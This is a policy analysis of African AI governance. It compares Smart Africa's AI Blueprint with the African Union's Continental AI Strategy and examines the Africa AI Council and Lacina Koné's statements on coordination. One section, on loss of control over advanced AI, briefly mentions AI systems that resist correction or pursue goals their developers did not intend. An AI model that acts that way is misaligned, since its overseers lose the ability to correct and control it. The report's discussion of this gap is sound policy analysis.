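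The documents' purposes probably mattered as much as who drafted them. Sedola and colleagues wrote the Blueprint for governments that mostly had no AI strategy and little AI industry, and strict laws may have seemed premature. The African Union has its own human rights treaty and responsibilities for peace and security, so it had to consider harms beyond an ICT ministry's usual concerns. The two explanations are hard to separate because institutions tend to choose drafters who suit their purpose.

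The ACHPR has been slow to produce the study of AI and human rights that it committed to in Resolution 473. *Have your say*, a notice from the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, reports that two commissioners, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, led the study. The draft came out for public comment on 8 April 2025, more than four years after the resolution, according to ICNL (2025), a group that works on the law governing civil society.

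The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) does not list the study among the documents the commissioners adopted at their spring 2026 session, nor does the ACHPR (2026) list it among those adopted at their July session. In July the commissioners reviewed draft guidelines on the responsibilities of technology companies operating in Africa.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

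Neither document discusses at length the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. The Blueprint notes that even the best-programmed device can make mistakes, and its rule on life-and-death decisions would limit the damage in some settings. It does not discuss systems that resist correction or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

The Continental AI Strategy mentions "existential risks" once, in its section on global governance, where it asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's participation in international debates about them. It proposes no technical or legal measures against these risks. Some of its other proposals could still be relevant. The Ethics Board would review the largest new systems, and a centre of excellence on AI safety would study threats to infrastructure and democratic institutions. But the African Union designed these bodies mainly to address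 misuse and social harm, and it does not ask them to test whether a system will remain under human control.

Geography may explain part of this omission. Companies outside Africa build the most advanced AI systems, so African regulators have few ways to influence how those companies train them. That makes a voice in global negotiations a reasonable priority, but African governments would still need a position to argue for.

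### Outside assessments

Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad* reports that the Continental Strategy drew considerable early praise from people working in policy, governance and data science, who welcomed it as a timely plan to benefit from AI and protect Africans from its harms. They praised the decision to have a strategy more than the quality of its safeguards.

Akana and King'ori give a more detailed reading in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, a paper from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They mostly describe the proposed system, but they add evidence for starting with existing law. Some African data protection laws already restrict automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, and regulators in Senegal and Morocco have used their powers against facial recognition. These cases suggest that a country can restrain some uses of AI before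 it passes an AI law, although Akana and King'ori found few such enforcement actions.

Their main concern is that African countries have different privacy procedures, security safeguards and transparency rules, so a company operating in several of them may face conflicting requirements. Benin, for example, plans to govern AI mostly by updating its existing institutions and regulations, while the African Union recommends a wider set of new bodies. The Union's proposed model laws would partly address this problem by giving governments a common text to start from. Since each government could change or ignore that text, the model laws would reduce the differences only if governments chose to coordinate.

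## Who coordinates African AI policy, and what Koné has said about it

Both documents call for African governments to coordinate their AI policies, but the Blueprint relies on Smart Africa to organise this and the Continental Strategy relies on the AU Commission. Since 2024 each organisation has pursued its own programme. Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, has said little in public about how the two should work together.

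### Two designs for coordination

In the Blueprint, Sedola and colleagues mainly want governments to learn from one another. Smart Africa had set up a regional working group in which officials, companies, civil society and academics exchanged advice on designing and carrying out national AI strategies. The Blueprint recommends adding benchmarks for governments to compare their strategies and a regional technical committee to set standards for AI datasets. It also proposes "independent advisory councils at national and continental levels" to advise on ethical principles, but doesn't specify who would appoint the continental council or whom it would advise.

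The African Union plans a more formal system. The Continental Strategy's section on global governance proposes a "high-level coordination mechanism" that would bring together AU member states, regional economic communities and the Union's own organs, with the AU Commission overseeing it. The mechanism's main job would be to strengthen Africa's position in international talks. A separate Advisory Board on AI would research governance, give technical assistance and train policymakers. AI would also go on the agenda of ministerial meetings and the summit of heads of state.

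Smart Africa has no named role in any of this. Companies and universities would take part through policy dialogues and workshops but would have no seat in the coordination mechanism.

The Blueprint's approach can start with a few willing countries, but it gives nobody authority to speak for the continent. The African Union is a member of the G20 and could present a common position there if its governments first agreed on one.

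### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa established the Africa AI Council in February 2025 (Benamara, *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future*, 2025). The Council launched at a meeting in Rabat, Morocco (Capital Business, *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness*, 2025). Smart Africa prepared the Council's strategy with Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and Qhala, a Kenyan company. With start-up money from the Gates Foundation, Qhala worked on a governance toolkit, an index of countries' AI talent and a framework for a pan-African research centre.

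Smart Africa planned to unveil the Council's fifteen members at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. The summit launched the Council, as ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa’s AI Council* reports, but the members were not named until seven months later. The summit also produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a political commitment that added no binding rules to the Continental Strategy.

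Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed the Africa AI Council at a meeting in Kigali and tasked it with leading "continental coordination" on computing, data, skills, markets and governance, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*. iAfrica describes the Council as an advisory body with thematic working groups. More than 400 people applied to join.

Smart Africa's board formally established the Council in November 2025, the month of the alliance's Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea. allAfrica lists the members:

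- **Ministers:** the ICT ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe.
- **Companies:** executives from Google, Microsoft, Orange and InstaDeep, an AI firm, and the head of the Tunisian publication Tunisie Haut Débit.
- **Research and philanthropy:** Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and the Gates Foundation's Africa director.

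None of the fifteen members represents the African Union or a regional economic community, or comes from a human rights commission or data protection authority. The Union's influence is indirect, through the AU Commission's part in selecting the members and its seat on Smart Africa's board.

The Africa AI Council resembles the continental advisory body that Sedola and colleagues proposed in 2021, but they wanted an independent council concerned with ethics. Seven of the Africa AI Council's members are serving ministers, and its subjects include investment and infrastructure. It held its first in-person meeting by early March 2026, according to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026).

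### The African Union's own programme

The Continental Strategy calls for a five-year implementation plan from the AU Commission that allows for the large differences between member states. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training, including for AU staff. Core projects would begin only in 2028, after a review.

ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* reports that the Union was using the plan to help governments include AI in their national development plans and align their strategies. The Union also held a policy dialogue during a 2025 technology fair in Ethiopia, with participants from more than 40 African countries, according to PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*. In February 2026 the AU Commission signed an agreement with Google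 on AI and digital capacity, according to the African Union. Google also has an executive on Smart Africa's Council.

AU officials have said little publicly about Smart Africa's role in AI. The Commission's part in choosing the Council's members is the clearest sign that it accepts the Council, but it doesn't mean the Union has delegated any of its work.

The African Union also has trouble coordinating its own bodies. In February 2025 its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, released *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, an AI roadmap by the Union's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). The agency presented the roadmap as a complement to the Continental Strategy, yet the roadmap refers to itself as "This Continental Strategy". A ministry could reasonably wonder which of the two to follow. In 2022 it was similarly unclear whether the agency's drafting work was part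 of the process ministers had begun in 2019.

The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) analysed 99 documents and found that, apart from the Continental Strategy and a few directives, most were general digital policies or communiqués. It concluded that the Union's AI mandates were non-binding, its drafts overlapped and its coordination was fragmented. Documents are imperfect evidence of how officials work together, since some coordination leaves no published record. But the study suggests that removing Smart Africa from AI policymaking would not by itself give the continent one clear policy.

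### What Koné has said

Koné often calls for common African rules but seldom mentions the African Union when he does. His clearest remarks on the Continental Strategy came at a United Nations forum in June 2025. Most of his other statements are general appeals for unity.

In his 2021 foreword to the Blueprint, Koné thanked seventeen partners, including the African Union, for sharing their insight, but did not give the African Union a special role. He also wrote the preface to *IA* (2021), a French-language collection on AI in Africa that opens with a chapter by Alain Kiyindou on making AI part of the pan-African project.

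Koné was more specific about trade in an interview for African Business' *AI will benefit Africa more than any other continent* (2023). Asked about the African Continental Free Trade Area, an African Union project, he said that "we need to support the efforts" of its secretariat, which was developing a protocol on digital trade. He expected the protocol to require states to work together once they approved it. In his account, an AU project supplied the rules and Smart Africa helped, though he was discussing trade rather than AI policy.

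Koné spoke to journalists about AI in Barcelona in February 2024. Afrik21's *For Lacina Koné, the future of digital technology and AI lies in Africa* reports that he urged African start-ups to build translation tools because large foreign companies would not do so for languages such as Wolof and Bambara. The article, published while the Continental Strategy was still in preparation, does not mention the African Union.

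The Union had adopted the Strategy by December 2024. In an interview with Ecofin Agency at a forum in Abidjan, Koné said that regulation was the biggest obstacle to Africa's digital growth and that countries had to harmonise their rules to attract investment (Nourou, 2024, *Africa’s Future Depends on Digital Technology*). He did not recommend the new Strategy, although the interview was an obvious opportunity to do so, and named the GSMA and the UN Economic Commission for Africa as partners in advising governments.

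African Business' *Data is the new oil* reports that, before the Kigali summit of April 2025, Koné again called for harmonised policies and said that African data must stay in Africa. His quoted remarks do not mention the African Union.

Two interviews published that May discussed the new Council. A podcast summary, Benamara's *Lacina Koné on AI, Connectivity and why Africa must lead itself* (2025), describes it as a task force "under the ICT ministers' umbrella". This probably means Smart Africa's council of ministers, although the African Union also has a committee of ICT ministers. In the other, Benamara's *Smart Africa on Harmonizing Connectivity, AI, and Investment for Africa’s Digital Future* (2025), Koné said the Council would help governments write national strategies, attract investment, promote local research and improve governance.

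Koné finally discussed the Continental Strategy in Norway in June, at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The captions in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) contain transcription errors, but his main points are clear. He said the Council's work on governance had to align with the African Union's AI strategy, and he also wanted it to follow the recommendations of a high-level UN group and take account of European safeguards.

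Later in the session a member of the audience asked him whether Smart Africa could bring governments together around a single policy. Koné replied that countries were sovereign and did not need identical strategies, only strategies that "fit together". He then described how Smart Africa was trying to achieve this:

1. It had collected about 18 national AI strategies since April.
2. It was comparing them with one another, with the UN recommendations and with the Continental Strategy.
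3. It would share the results with its council of ICT ministers from July.
4. The work would then go to regulators.

This is the peer exchange and benchmarking that the Blueprint recommended, with the Continental Strategy added as a standard for comparison. Koné said about 90% of the national strategies covered ethics, inclusion and sustainability, and questioned whether they would attract private investment. He did not mention sending the results to the AU Commission, which plans to monitor national strategies itself.

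In an undated article, *Smart Africa’s Strategic Role in the EU–Africa Alliance*, Koné gives Smart Africa a larger role. He writes that the AU Commission has endorsed Smart Africa, and that its role in relations with Europe is to provide "continental mechanisms" for expanding bilateral and regional projects. He adds that when Europe wants a partner for a common digital market, Smart Africa ensures that Africa "speaks with one voice". This is hard to reconcile with the Continental Strategy, at least on AI, because the Strategy calls for the AU Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates.

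At the Conakry summit in November 2025, Koné called Smart Africa "an operational institution", no longer just a consultative alliance. The Africa News Agency interview, *African artificial intelligence must be inclusive and rooted in our realities* (2025), covers the alliance's projects but not the African Union. When Smart Africa announced the Council's members that month, Koné said its mandate came from "our Board".

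In another undated interview, GIZ's *The old Africa does not exist anymore*, Koné expected regional blocs such as the East African Community and ECOWAS to integrate their digital markets first. "We will then bring these together," he said. He did not mention the African Union, though the other interviewee, Anna Sophie Herken of GIZ, did. China Daily's *AI amplifies human potential* (2026) reports that Koné spoke of partnership, shared standards and mutual trust in technology at a forum in Xi'an, China, in July 2026. It does not mention the Union either.

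Koné's remarks in Norway are the best evidence that he accepts the Continental Strategy as a standard for Smart Africa's work, but they don't show that he wants the AU Commission to supervise that work. His silence elsewhere is weaker evidence, since interviewers choose the questions and a director general naturally promotes his own organisation.

### Whether the Council duplicates the Union's advisers

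The Continental Strategy schedules the creation of the AU Advisory Board on AI for 2025–26, but it is unclear whether the Union has appointed any members. The table therefore compares the Africa AI Council with the planned board and with the expert panel the Union already had.

| | Africa AI Council | AU Advisory Board on AI | AU High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Smart Africa's board | African Union (planned) | African Union |
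| Members | Seven ministers and eight people from outside government | Not specified | Academics and other experts |
| Main work | Recommendations on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance | Governance research, technical assistance and training | Advice and strategies on new technologies |

The Council partly duplicates the planned board, since both would advise governments on AI governance and help them develop policy. The Council has a larger role in computing and investment, and its ministers can take recommendations directly to their governments. It could share its research and advice with the African Union, but neither the announcement of its members nor Koné's account of its work includes a duty to report to the AU Commission.

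The African Union asks every member state to develop an AI strategy. At the forum in Norway, however, Qhala's chief executive, Shikoh Gitau, said that not every country needed one and that writing one would be premature for some. Qhala's governance toolkit helps officials decide whether to begin with principles, a policy framework or a full strategy. A Central African government with a general digital plan but no AI strategy could follow both pieces of advice if the Union is willing to wait, but a small ministry would have to work that out for itself.

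Safety research could produce another overlap. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025), Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo urge the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary working group on the risks of advanced AI and to set up a permanent regional task force. The African Union plans its own safety centre and expert group. Because African countries have few specialists in this field, the Council's bodies and the Union's would probably compete for the same people.

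### The case for two bodies

The best argument for keeping Smart Africa's separate role is speed. The African Union adopted its strategy five years after its ministers requested a working group. Smart Africa held an in-person meeting of its Council about thirteen months after announcing it, even with the delay in naming members. But choosing fifteen advisers is much easier than securing agreement among 55 states, so the comparison overstates Smart Africa's advantage.

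Smart Africa's projects are better evidence of how it coordinates policy. Koné told Ecofin that a member country chooses a priority, after which Smart Africa prepares a concept note, a master plan and a pilot. If the pilot succeeds, private partners take over wider deployment. In the GIZ interview he said that Rwanda, Ghana and Benin had piloted a system for recognising one another's digital identities and that eighteen more countries were joining. The first three could test the system without waiting for the rest of the continent. A similar AI pilot might let a few health ministries test rules for sharing medical images before the African Union asked every country to adopt them.

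The African Union has the stronger claim to make policy for the whole continent. Smart Africa has 42 members, which leaves out about thirteen AU member states, and companies have votes on its steering committee. The Union can also put a treaty or a common negotiating position before all its governments. It would make sense for Smart Africa to test proposals and for the Union to decide which should become continental policy, but neither organisation has published an agreement to divide AI work this way.

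Funding is a problem for both. The African Union has to raise much of the money for the Continental Strategy in the same years it is supposed to set up the new bodies. Koné acknowledged the funding gap at the forum in Norway. He contrasted Africa with the United States, where he put announced AI investment at $500 billion, and argued for a fund combining public and private money.

Neema Iyer, the founder of Pollicy, asked at the same session how governments would put "all these beautiful policies and frameworks" into practice. She called for African funding models and closer scrutiny of AI funders and their interests. Such scrutiny is relevant to the Africa AI Council, because the Gates Foundation paid for some of the Council's preparatory work and one of the foundation's officials is now a member. These ties do not show that the foundation controls the Council's advice, but publishing the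 Council's budget and its members' interests would make its independence easier to judge.
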